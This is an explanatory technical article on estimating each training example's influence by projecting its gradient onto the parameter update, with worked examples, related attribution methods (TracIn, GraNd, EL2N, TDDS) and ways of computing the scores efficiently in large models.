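# Projecting Per-Sample Gradients onto Parameter Updates to Measure Each Training Example's Influence

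## What the measure asks and the ideas it uses

Projecting per-sample gradients onto parameter updates is a machine learning method for estimating how much each training example contributed to the changes training made to a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers it contains. Training changes the parameters in many small steps. Each step combines the changes that many examples would produce on their own, some of which reinforce one another while others cancel. To identify which examples moved the parameters in the direction they went, the method computes how far the change from a single example points in the same direction as the change that actually happened.

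The method is a form of data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. People use data attribution to find mislabelled examples, discard data that adds little, or see what happened during a training run. Attribution methods often disagree about which examples matter, partly because researchers use the word "influence" for several different quantities.

### How training moves the parameters

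*Deep Learning* (Higham and Higham, 2018) introduces its subject with a very small network that classifies points on a map into two categories, which could stand for successful and failed oil-drilling sites. The network has 23 parameters and is trained on ten labelled points. A loss function measures its error as half the squared distance between its output and the correct answer, averaged over the ten points. Because the points stay fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make the loss small.

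Suppose one parameter increases slightly while the other 22 stay put. The loss rises or falls at some rate. The list of all 23 such rates is the gradient. It is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step.

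The training loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is the average of the per-sample gradients $g_n$, where $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on example $n$ alone. A gradient-descent step is therefore a sum of terms, one per example. The projection method depends on this fact, which makes it possible to ask how much each example contributed to the step.

Averaging over every example at every step takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large, so each step usually uses a small random subset, called a minibatch. One full pass through the training set is called an epoch. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on the 50,000 training pictures of the CIFAR-10 benchmark in minibatches of 1,000 for 270 epochs. Training therefore took 50 steps per epoch and 13,500 steps in all, and each picture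 was used in 270 of them. A step can lower the loss on some examples and raise it on others. Higham and Higham point out that even with a tiny learning rate, a step computed from one random example is not guaranteed to lower the loss over the whole training set.

### Comparing two directions

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The projection of one vector onto another is the part of the first that lies along the second's direction, and its signed length is the inner product divided by the length of the second vector. This division doesn't change the ranking of examples compared with the same update,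 so "projection" in this field often means the inner product alone.

Higham and Higham use the inner product to explain why gradient descent steps against the gradient. For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly the inner product of the gradient and the step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a step of a given length makes this inner product most negative when it points exactly opposite to the gradient. The projection method applies the same calculation to the gradient $g_n$ of one example and a step that many examples produced jointly. That step is the accumulated update $\Delta\theta$, the total change in the parameters over some stretch of training. The projection score of example $n$ is $s_n = -g_n \cdot \Delta\theta$, with a minus sign because gradients point in the direction of increasing loss.

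As an example of the score, the table lists gradients for a made-up model with two parameters and four training examples. The gradients average to (0.75, 0), so with a learning rate of 0.4 the update is (−0.3, 0).

| Example | Per-sample gradient | Gradient length | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.6 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| D | (0, −5) | 5 | 0 |

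C and D have the largest gradients, but these point in opposite directions and cancel, so the parameters move along neither. A and B account for all of the movement, in a ratio of two to one.

### Straight lines and curvature

The inner product can stand in for a change in loss because of the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curved surface near a point with the flat plane that touches it there. For the loss $\ell_n$ on one example,

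$$\ell_n(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \ell_n(\theta) + g_n \cdot \Delta\theta .$$

Rearranging gives $\ell_n(\theta) - \ell_n(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx s_n$. If the linear approximation is accurate, a positive score means the update lowered the example's loss by about $s_n$.

The Hessian describes the curvature that the plane misses. It is a table with one row and one column per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Its size grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the 23-parameter network has a Hessian of 529 entries. Garima and colleagues trained a network of 240,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, and although that network is tiny by current standards, its Hessian has 57.6 billion entries. Attribution methods that need the Hessian, or its inverse, which is even harder to compute, have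 to approximate it. The projection score doesn't use the Hessian, but this introduces an error that depends on the size of the step.

A lemma in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a paper on training with negative reasoning samples, gives the size of that error. If the update is $-\eta G$, the fall in example $i$'s loss is exactly

$$\eta\, g_i^\top G - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, G^\top H_i\, G,$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of that example's loss at some point along the step. If the gradient of $\ell_i$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (here $L$ is a constant, not the loss), the error of the first-order term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} L \eta^2 \|G\|^2$. Halving the learning rate halves the score and cuts the bound on its error to a quarter.

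That is a worst case, and $L$ is rarely known for a real network, so measurements are more useful. On the digit network, Garima and colleagues compared the first-order estimate with the true change in loss, step by step, for 100 random test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) made a similar check on the language model GPT-2 and found that the relative error was generally under 10% with the first-order term alone and under 4% once they added the Hessian term. Both results are for single steps, and they don't justify treating an entire epoch as one straight step, because the gradients change along the way.

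### Three meanings of influence

An "influential" training example could be the answer to any of these questions:

1. What did the example do to the parameters in this run?
2. Whose loss did an update lower?
3. What would be different had the example been absent?

The question is about what happened in this run, with its one sequence of minibatches and one starting point. Wang and colleagues argue that methods based on retraining cannot answer it, because they average over all the models the learning algorithm might have produced and so give any two of those models the same scores. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that when a model's learning affects the data it later collects, the unit of attribution should be an occurrence, meaning a particular example seen at a particular moment by a learner in a particular state. The same example seen at another time is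 a causally distinct occurrence. A projection score is also specific to an occurrence, since both the gradient and the update belong to a particular moment.

The question about whose loss fell concerns benefit, which Sundararajan and Krichene (2022) distinguish from contribution in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*. They consider people who both supply data to a system and receive predictions from it, and they separate a person's outflow (what their data does for others) from their inflow (what others' data does for them). In a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by averaging the most similar training examples, a person with very unusual data is never among anyone else's neighbours and contributes nothing, yet still gets predictions built from other people's data. Gradient descent is more balanced, because the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order. Sundararajan and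 Krichene prove that a person's expected inflow and outflow are equal under a gradient-based measure if training and deployment data come from the same distribution and the minibatches are independent.

Because of this symmetry, the projection score can measure both an example's contribution to an update and its benefit from it, but only in a special case. In a single plain gradient-descent step on a minibatch of $b$ examples that includes example $n$, the example's own push on the parameters is $-(\eta/b)\,g_n$, and the inner product of that push with the whole update is $s_n$ times the constant $\eta/b$. The score therefore measures how far the example pushed the parameters in the direction of the update and, to first order, how much the step lowered the example's loss. An example outside the minibatch contributes nothing to that step, but it can still have a large positive score because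 the update from other examples also lowered its loss. It is therefore safest to read the score as a measure of how much the update lowered an example's loss, and as a measure of contribution only for examples that took part.

When most people hear the word "influence", they think of the question about absence. The direct way to answer it is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and comparing the results. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, this usually takes too much computation, and the common substitute is the influence function, a tool from 1970s robust statistics that estimates the effect of giving one example slightly more weight.

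Projection scores can understate or overstate the effect of removing an example, so they don't answer the absence question. In the table above, example D scores zero, but removing it and averaging the remaining three gradients changes the update to roughly (−0.4, −0.67), dominated by a pull from C that D had been cancelling. Conversely, two identical examples can both score highly, although deleting one may change almost nothing because the other remains. Garima and colleagues use near-copies to argue against the absence question, since the copies together clearly mattered. That seems fair if the aim is to explain a run, but someone deciding whether to delete one of the copies needs to know what would happen without it.

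Different questions about influence can produce very different rankings of the same training examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, with a regularised logistic regression. They chose that model because it has a single best solution, so they could compute the quantities accurately and keep approximation error out of the comparison. They measured each example's effect on the loss of a chosen query, and varied only the training process assumed to follow the intervention. Five training steps gave nearly the same ranking as one. Training the model to its new optimum, which is the response an influence function describes, gave a ranking almost uncorrelated with the one-step ranking. The gap may be wider or narrower in a deep network, but a better approximation would not close it.

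Gradient inner products can describe either what happened in training or what would have happened. Sundararajan and Krichene describe them as a record of the work done during training. Li and colleagues treat them as the change in the query's loss if the model took one extra step on the example. Both descriptions are correct, but neither covers what would have happened without the example, because the rest of training can undo the example's effect or build on it.

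When the model also shapes its own future data, as in reinforcement learning, even the question of what would change if an example were absent has two versions. Rege distinguishes replaying the same later data to the altered learner from letting that learner collect new data, and gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. With a fixed dataset, the two effects are the same.

### Where the idea comes from

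The best-known step-by-step method is TracIn, which Garima and colleagues introduced in 2020. It tracks the loss on one test example during training and attributes each change to the training examples used at that step. When each step uses one example, the attributions sum exactly to the total change in loss. When a step uses a minibatch, there is no obvious way to divide the change among its examples. A first-order approximation solves this problem because it is linear. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the change becomes a constant times a sum of inner products, one for each training example in the batch. TracIn compares a training example's gradient with the test example's gradient, while the projection score compares that gradient with the parameter update.

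A simpler approach uses only the length of each gradient. In 2015 Goodfellow, in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, published a fast way to compute these lengths, which others already wanted so that they could sample examples with large gradients more often. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, averaged the length over ten independent training runs to get the GraNd score, which they used to rank examples for dataset pruning. They justify the score with a bound. Removing an example from a step can change the rate at which any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the length of the removed gradient. A short gradient therefore guarantees a small effect, but a long one doesn't guarantee a large effect, and they acknowledge in a footnote that large gradients may cancel out, as C and D do. The first version of their paper also reported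 that the score worked on untrained networks. Kirsch traced that result to a software bug, and the corrected paper reports that scores computed before training perform poorly.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Spanning Training Progress*, built a pruning method called Temporal Dual-Depth Scoring, or TDDS, around the projection. They argue that a gradient's length can miss changes in an example's contribution, because the example's gradient can stay the same from one epoch to the next while the dataset's combined gradient changes direction. So they project each example's gradient onto the gradient accumulated over the epoch, a step they credit to earlier work by Du and others. They then rank examples by how much the absolute value of this projection varies across a window of typically ten epochs. Because they take the absolute value first, an epoch that raised an example's loss counts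 the same as one that lowered it by an equal amount.

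## From a sample's gradient to its share of an update

The simplest case of the projection score is one full-batch step, in which every training example takes part and every gradient comes from the same parameter values. Write $G = \sum_j g_j$ for the sum of the per-sample gradients. The update is $\Delta\theta = -\eta G$, so the score of example $n$ is

$$s_n = -g_n \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, g_n \cdot G .$$

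Many training programs average the gradients instead of adding them. With the same learning rate, averaging divides every score by the number of examples, so the scores keep the same order and proportions.

Three training examples and two parameters are enough to show how the score behaves. Let the gradients be $g_1 = (3, 0)$, $g_2 = (1, 2)$ and $g_3 = (-2, 1)$, and let the learning rate be $\eta = 0.1$. The gradients add up to $G = (2, 3)$, so the parameters move by $-\eta G = (-0.2, -0.3)$.

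| Example | Gradient length | Inner product with G | Score | Scalar projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.66 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.24 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.28 | −0.12 |

Example 1 has the longest gradient, but example 2 has the highest score. The gradients of examples 2 and 3 are the same length, but their scores have opposite signs.

### Inner product, scalar projection and cosine

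The score is in units of loss. To first order, the step lowers example 2's loss by 0.8 and raises example 3's by 0.1. Scores in these units can be added across examples and steps, so this is the right form for dividing a step among examples or totalling an example's scores over a run.

The scalar projection divides the score by the length of the update, here about 0.36. The learning rate cancels, leaving the rate at which the example's loss falls per unit of distance the parameters move. This makes it better for comparing a long step early in training with a short one near the end. Zhang and colleagues speak of projected gradients in TDDS, but their formula does not divide by the length of the accumulated gradient. Their score can therefore change between epochs when the accumulated gradient gets shorter, even if the example's own gradient and the angle between the two stay the same.

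The cosine also divides out the length of the example's own gradient, leaving only the angle. It always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easy to compare across models and datasets. But it is a poor measure of how much an example contributes to the update, because an example that the model already fits almost perfectly can have a tiny gradient and a cosine near 1.

The same choice comes up when comparing two examples. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) calls two inputs similar if a parameter change designed to alter the network's output for one would also alter its output for the other. This leads to an inner product divided by the squared length of one of the two gradients, which, unlike the plain inner product or the cosine, depends on which input comes first. The paper uses gradients of the network's output instead of the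 loss because, with noisy labels, the loss gradients left at the end of training point in random directions. The projection score has to use loss gradients, since training follows the loss, so late in training on noisy labels it will partly measure that noise.

### A sum over pairs

Because $G$ is a sum, the score splits into one term for each example in the step:

$$s_n = \eta \sum_j g_n \cdot g_j = \eta \|g_n\|^2 + \eta \sum_{j \neq n} g_n \cdot g_j .$$

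For the three examples, the inner products of all the pairs are as follows.

| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 9 | 3 | −6 | 6 |
| $g_2$ | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| $g_3$ | −6 | 0 | 5 | −1 |

Example 1 has the largest entry, 9, but its gradient conflicts with example 3's, which removes most of that advantage. A step on example 3 alone would have lowered example 3's loss, but example 1's contribution raises that loss by more. The gradients of examples 2 and 3 are at right angles, so neither example affects the other's loss.

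The diagonal entries are squared lengths, so they are never negative. They measure self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the intuition that an example unlike any other should have high self-influence, because only training on that example brings its loss down. Mislabelled examples are the typical case.

With many examples, the off-diagonal entries can matter far more. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) compares two extremes for $m$ examples whose gradients all have the same length. $\|G\|^2$ is $m$ times the squared length of one gradient if the gradients are at right angles, and $m^2$ times the squared length if they are identical. With 1,000 examples and the same learning rate, the total loss therefore falls 1,000 times faster in the identical case, to first order.

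Real gradients lie somewhere in between. Chatterjee imagines two examples, each with two equally good directions for reducing its loss, one specific to that example and one shared by both. When the gradients are summed, the shared component appears twice and each specific component once, so the parameters move twice as far in the direction that helps both examples. Chatterjee hypothesizes that this bias towards shared directions explains why gradient descent finds common patterns where they exist and fits examples individually where they don't.

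The average of all the entries in the pair table is a natural measure of how well a set of gradients agrees, but its size is hard to interpret. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of an average of 17.5, which could be good or bad. The paper divides this average by the average of the diagonal entries, which corresponds to the loss reduction if each example could take its own step. The resulting coherence is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they cancel completely. The three examples have an overall average of 1.44 and a diagonal average of 6.33, which gives a coherence of 0.23. Three gradients at right angles would give 0.33, so these three oppose each other more than they reinforce each other.

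### Benefit and contribution

Because the inner product is symmetric, the score of a full-batch step has two readings. As a benefit, it is the amount by which the whole step lowers example $n$'s own loss. As a contribution, it is the amount by which example $n$'s part of the step, $-\eta g_n$, lowers the total loss, whose gradient is $G$. To first order,

$$\underbrace{-g_n \cdot (-\eta G)}_{\text{benefit}} \;=\; \underbrace{-G \cdot (-\eta g_n)}_{\text{contribution}} .$$

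In the pair table, the sum of an example's row is its benefit, and the sum of its column is its contribution. The two sums are equal because each row matches the corresponding column.

Example 3 shows that benefit and contribution are different quantities, even though their values agree. The step raises example 3's loss by 0.1, so its benefit is −0.1. To find its contribution, we leave its gradient out of the step but still count its loss in the total. The parameters then move by (−0.4, −0.2), and the total loss falls by 1.4 instead of 1.3. Including example 3's gradient therefore reduces the fall in total loss by 0.1, so its contribution is also −0.1.

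The equality depends on the conditions of the full-batch step, and ordinary training breaks several of them. Suppose a minibatch contains only examples 1 and 2. Example 3 contributes nothing to that step, yet its score is −0.6. Score and contribution can also differ for examples in the minibatch. The step lowers example 1's loss by 1.2, but example 1's own share of the step lowers the combined loss of all three examples by only 0.6, because it raises example 3's loss. For a member of a minibatch, the score equals its contribution to reducing the minibatch's loss, which can differ a lot from its contribution to reducing the loss of the whole training set.

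Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, causes a different problem because it mixes a fading sum of earlier gradients into each step. If the model has just learned an example perfectly, the example's current gradient is zero, and so is its score. But its earlier gradients are still moving the parameters and may still be changing other examples' losses. In a full-batch step with momentum, the examples' total benefit still equals their total contribution, but the two no longer match example by example. The optimiser Adam also uses momentum, and it rescales the step separately for each parameter.

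Sundararajan and Krichene add that clipping or normalising gradients can break the balance, because it changes the update but not the gradient of the loss being measured. Shortening the whole step scales every benefit and every contribution by the same factor, so they stay equal. However, differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, clips each example's gradient separately. An example with a long gradient then contributes less to the update than its unclipped gradient would, while still benefiting in full from the other examples' contributions.

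Over a longer stretch such as an epoch, the gradients also come from different parameter values. A score that uses example $n$'s gradient from the start of the epoch pairs it with gradients that other examples produced later. Swapping two examples changes which gradient is early and which is late, so the score is no longer symmetric. Zhang and colleagues derive their score as if an epoch were a single full-batch step, leaving out the minibatch updates within it. Garima and colleagues have a version of TracIn that computes both gradients at the same saved checkpoint. This keeps the symmetry, but the training example's gradient at the checkpoint is only a stand-in for the one used in the actual update.

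### Reciprocity over a whole run

Sundararajan and Krichene tested how much of the symmetry holds in practice on three models. One was a film recommender trained on 100,000 ratings from 943 people. They split the ratings at random into a training set and a deployment set, and summed gradient inner products over 1,000 full-batch steps. The correlation between the effect of a person's data on others and the effect of others' data on that person was 0.89 for a single split and 0.97 after averaging over ten. On average over the splits, every person gained from other people's data, but about 11% had a negative effect on others. Both effects were small for these people, so they hardly change the correlation.

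Training for too long weakened the balance. In a model that predicted the progress of diabetes from the records of 442 people, the smaller of a person's two flows was at least 76% of the larger for three quarters of the people after 200 steps. After 1,000 steps, the 76% had dropped to 20%, although the loss on the deployment data had risen by only about 1%. Sundararajan and Krichene suggest that the individual gradients were still large while their sum was close to zero, so the method assigned large credits and debits for steps that barely moved the parameters.

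The symmetry in these results could come from measuring influence with gradient inner products. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, tested for it by retraining models. They measured how removing training data changed the loss on test data, and then how adding that test data to the training set changed the loss on the original training data. For single examples in a logistic regression, the correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.97 to nearly 1 across three image datasets.

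For a convolutional network, the effect of any single example was too small to separate from the randomness of training, so Ko and colleagues compared 30 groups of training images in which the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 100%. They found correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. These are weaker evidence of symmetry than they appear, because groups that differ so sharply in quality are easy to rank whichever direction of influence is measured. The experiment doesn't establish whether the symmetry holds for individual examples in a deep network. Influence functions are exactly symmetric because the Hessian they use is symmetric.

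Ko and colleagues also use the symmetry to find which training examples matter for one test example. They train the model a little further on the test example and measure how the loss changes on each training example. This requires gradients only for the test example.

### Signed shares of a step

Adding up the scores of all the examples in a full-batch step gives

$$\sum_n s_n = \eta \, G \cdot G = \eta \|G\|^2 ,$$

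which is the first-order fall in the total loss. Each example therefore has a share of the step, $g_n \cdot G / \|G\|^2$, and the shares add up to 1. In the three-example set the inner products 6, 8 and −1 add up to 13, so the shares are 46%, 62% and −8%. The positive shares come to more than 100% because they have to make up for what example 3 took away.

This method splits the effect of a conflict equally between the two examples involved. The conflict between examples 1 and 3 contributes −6 to $\|G\|^2$ twice, and each example is assigned one of these terms. A result from Wang and colleagues supports the equal split, although one could argue that example 1 should be assigned more because its gradient is longer. Wang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result by averaging what each participant adds to every group it could join. To first order,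 an example's contribution to the step changes a given loss by the same amount whichever other examples are included, so the average equals that amount. Wang and colleagues prove this for the loss on a held-out example. If the total training loss is used instead, the Shapley value is $s_n$.

The argument holds only where the linear approximation is accurate. When Wang and colleagues include curvature, an example's contribution depends on the rest of the batch, and having many copies of an example reduces the value of each one.

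Shares become unstable when the gradients nearly cancel. For example, the gradients (10, 0) and (−9, 0) sum to (1, 0), so their shares are 1,000% and −900%. These percentages are correct, but they describe a tiny step, so it makes sense to report the raw scores next to them.

The same division works for groups of examples. Chatterjee trained a network on handwritten digits after shuffling the labels of 25%, 50% or 75% of the images, then computed the shares of the images with intact labels and of those with corrupt labels. At 25% and 50%, the intact images had the larger share at first, but after a few steps the corrupt images did. Chatterjee attributes this reversal to the network having already fitted the intact images. It disappeared when Chatterjee assigned the tags "intact" and "corrupt" at random, so it was probably not an effect of group size. At 75%, the corrupt images had the larger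 share throughout, probably because there were so many of them. The estimates are rough because they use the gradients of 400 images for 600 of the network's roughly 1.6 million weights.

### Why gradient length is only a bound

The gradient norm score leaves out all of these interactions. In symbols, the GraNd score that Paul and colleagues give an example at time $t$ is

$$\text{GraNd}_t(n) = \mathbb{E}\,\|g_n\| ,$$

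where the expectation covers the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the minibatches. The averaging is essential, as Paul and colleagues report that gradient lengths from early in a single run did not work for choosing which examples to keep.

The bound that justifies the score takes one line of algebra. Removing example $j$ from a step changes the first-order fall in some other example's loss by $\eta\, |g_* \cdot g_j|$, where $g_*$ is that other example's gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

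$$\eta\, |g_* \cdot g_j| \le \eta\, \|g_*\| \, \|g_j\| .$$

The factor $\eta \|g_*\|$ is the same no matter which example is removed, so ranking examples by gradient length ranks them by the largest effect they could have. Paul and colleagues prove this for a single step and note that extending the result to several steps is complicated, because the gradients of the network's outputs change during training.

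A contribution also depends on the angle, and the bound assumes the most extreme angle possible. The same inequality limits the size of a projection score to $\eta \|g_n\| \|G\|$, which is 0.81 for examples 2 and 3. Example 2 scores 0.8, close to the limit, while example 3 scores −0.1. Their gradient norm scores are equal, although example 2 did the most to lower the total loss and example 3 raised it.

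The EL2N score simplifies GraNd further by replacing the gradient with the model's error. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the error vector is the list of these probabilities minus the correct answer, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. EL2N is the expected length of that vector,

$$\text{EL2N}_t(n) = \mathbb{E}\,\|p_n - y_n\| .$$

If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and two others 0.2 and 0.1, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with a length of 0.37. If it gives the true class 0.05 and the others 0.9 and 0.05, the length is 1.31.

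EL2N approximates GraNd when the gradients of the network's raw outputs, one for each class, are roughly orthogonal and similar in length across classes and examples. With cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient is the sum of these output gradients weighted by the entries of the error vector, so under those conditions its length is roughly proportional to the length of the error vector. In the experiments by Paul and colleagues, the approximation became accurate after a few epochs. EL2N doesn't measure direction in parameter space, so two examples with the same error vector get the same score even if their gradients point in opposite directions.

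There is also experimental evidence that length alone can't account for how a group of examples affects training. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) studies training at the edge of stability, where the curvature of the loss is about as sharp as the step size allows and some groups of examples have an advantage over others. The paper compares outliers displaced in a shared direction with outliers displaced just as far in random directions. The advantage collapsed when the directions were random, which shouldn't have happened if only size mattered. This supports the projection score only indirectly, because the experiment concerns the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, not the direction of the parameter update.

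## Computing the projection for every sample

A projection score is a single number, but the gradient used to compute it has one entry for each model parameter. In *Select or Project?* (2026), Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth studied a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, where one example's gradient takes up about 4.7 GB. Ordinary training never produces these gradients separately, because backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, returns only their sum or average over the batch.

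### Forming every gradient

The direct method computes each $g_n$ and takes its inner product with $\Delta\theta$. A program that handles one example at a time can discard each gradient after scoring it, so it needs memory for only one gradient and the update. The arithmetic is about the same as for one pass over the whole batch, but Goodfellow notes that separate passes are very slow in practice because matrix routines are most efficient when they process many examples together.

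Computing all the gradients in parallel avoids the slow loop but can require enough memory to hold one full gradient per example. For 32 examples and the 1.2-billion-parameter model, that would be about 150 GB.

The actual overhead can be much lower, as *Per-example Gradients* (Roulet and Agarwala, 2026) shows for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. Training already stores each layer's inputs for the backward pass. For a layer with inputs of width $D$ and outputs of width $F$, the stored inputs for a sequence of $L$ tokens contain $L \times D$ numbers, while the layer's gradient contains $D \times F$. If $L > F$, the gradient is smaller than the stored inputs and can temporarily use their memory. Roulet and Agarwala tested this with a variant of Adam that squares each example's gradient before averaging. On a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, its peak memory was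 almost the same as ordinary Adam's. In a further test on seven standard training tasks, the overhead was modest for the three transformers, but for the other models memory use could double and some steps took much longer.

### Using the structure of a linear layer

Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $\delta$ be the output error, meaning the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for $W$ is then the outer product $\delta a^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i a_j$. If $U$ is the part of $\Delta\theta$ that belongs to this layer,

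$$\langle \delta a^\top, U \rangle = \sum_{i,j} \delta_i \, U_{ij} \, a_j = \delta^\top U a .$$

The program multiplies the input by $U$, as if $U$ were the weights, and takes the inner product of the result with the output error. It never forms the gradient. For example, let

$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

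Then $Ua = (0.3, 0.5)$ and $\delta^\top U a = 0.3 - 1.0 = -0.7$, so this layer adds 0.7 to the example's score. The full score is the sum of these contributions over all layers.

*In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward* (Müller, Biedenkapp and Hutter, 2021) uses this formula to compare each example's gradient with the gradient of the next batch. The paper also derives a similar formula for convolutions, the layers that slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across an image. The program runs the convolution with the update in place of the kernel, multiplies the result entry by entry by the output error, and sums the products. On an image classifier, the method increased training time by less than 25% and memory use by less than 80%.

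A language model applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so the contributions add up over positions:

$$\langle g_n, U \rangle = \sum_{t} \delta_t^\top U a_t .$$

The example's projection is the sum of all the terms. Attention mixes information between tokens, so $\delta_t$ isn't the derivative of the loss at token $t$ alone. For this reason, Roulet and Agarwala caution against reading each term as the score of one token.

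Goodfellow's 2015 method also uses the outer product to compute the squared length of a gradient, which is $\|\delta\|^2 \|a\|^2$ for a single input vector. For two examples $i$ and $j$, the inner product of the gradients is $(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)(a_i \cdot a_j)$, which Wang and colleagues use to compare training examples with a validation example. With sequences, both formulas need a term for every pair of positions. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) puts the memory for the length calculation at $2T^2$ numbers per example, where $T$ is the number of tokens, compared with $pd$ for the full gradient of a layer with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the length calculation stops saving memory at about 2,900 tokens. The projection score avoids this because it applies $U$ to each position only once.

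But the formula needs $U$, which isn't available during a training step until the backward pass has reached the layer. Running the batch a second time solves this but nearly doubles the running time. Keeping every intermediate result also works, but takes too much memory in a large model. In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep only $a$ and $\delta$ for each layer. The output errors replace stored layer outputs that the backward pass no longer needs, so peak memory stays close to that of ordinary training. They compare examples with a target gradient instead of an update, but both calculations use the same two quantities.

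Scoring an update accumulated over an epoch requires an extra pass if the score uses gradients from the start of the epoch. The program has to save the parameters at the start, wait for the epoch to end, and then compute the scores with the saved parameters.

### One forward pass with derivatives

Backpropagation computes how one number, the loss, changes with each parameter. Forward-mode differentiation computes how every output changes when all the parameters move in one chosen direction. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains that a single forward run gives both the function's value and its derivative along that direction, without computing the gradient.

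Applied to the vector of losses of a batch, with $\Delta\theta$ as the direction, this gives

$$(g_1 \cdot \Delta\theta, \; g_2 \cdot \Delta\theta, \; \dots, \; g_B \cdot \Delta\theta),$$

and changing the signs gives the scores of all $B$ examples. In JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, the function for this is `jax.jvp`, as *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) notes.

Forward mode computes a rate of change alongside every value in the network. In a linear layer, the output is $Wa$ and its rate of change is $Ua + W\dot{a}$, where $\dot{a}$ is the rate of change of the input. As a small example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts $\theta x$ and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$, with $\theta = 1$ and $\Delta\theta = -0.1$. For a sample with $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, the prediction is 2 and its rate of change is −0.2. The loss therefore changes at a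 rate of $(2 - 1) \times (-0.2) = -0.2$, and the score is 0.2. For $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, the same calculation gives a score of −0.2.

Forward mode can compute the projection in one run because the projection needs only one direction. A whole gradient would take one run per parameter, which is slow (*Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, 2015). A linear layer requires about three matrix multiplications, roughly as many as in an ordinary training step, and the program doesn't have to store the layers' inputs for a backward pass. Each further update requires another run, whereas stored pairs of $a$ and $\delta$ can be reused for several updates.

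Forward mode, the layer formula and the direct method all give the same score, up to rounding.

### Compressing the gradients

These exact methods need the update at the time of scoring. Comparing the same gradients with updates chosen later requires recomputing or storing them, and storing them in full is often impossible. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, put the size of one gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model at 62.4 GB.

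Random projection reduces the gradient and the update to $k$ dimensions by multiplying both by the same random matrix. With suitable scaling, the inner product stays the same on average, but any one estimate contains noise. For a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the typical error is about $\|g_n\| \|\Delta\theta\| / \sqrt{k}$. With $k = 10{,}000$, that is 1% of the product of the two lengths. This error is small for a gradient that points along the update, but for a gradient whose cosine with the update is 0.01, it is as large as the score and can easily flip its sign.

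The alternative is to keep the gradients of only a few layers. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared the two approaches on 988 examples from a model's fine-tuning data. They paraphrased each example and checked whether the paraphrase's gradient was more similar to the original's than to those of four close alternatives. When another language model did the paraphrasing, the original was the closest match by full gradient 99.3% of the time. When the model under study wrote its own answers to paraphrased prompts, this fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. A small set of layer components, chosen for their accuracy on this task, reached about 36%. Preparing the comparisons took about 4 hours with the selected components and over 900 hours with random projections.

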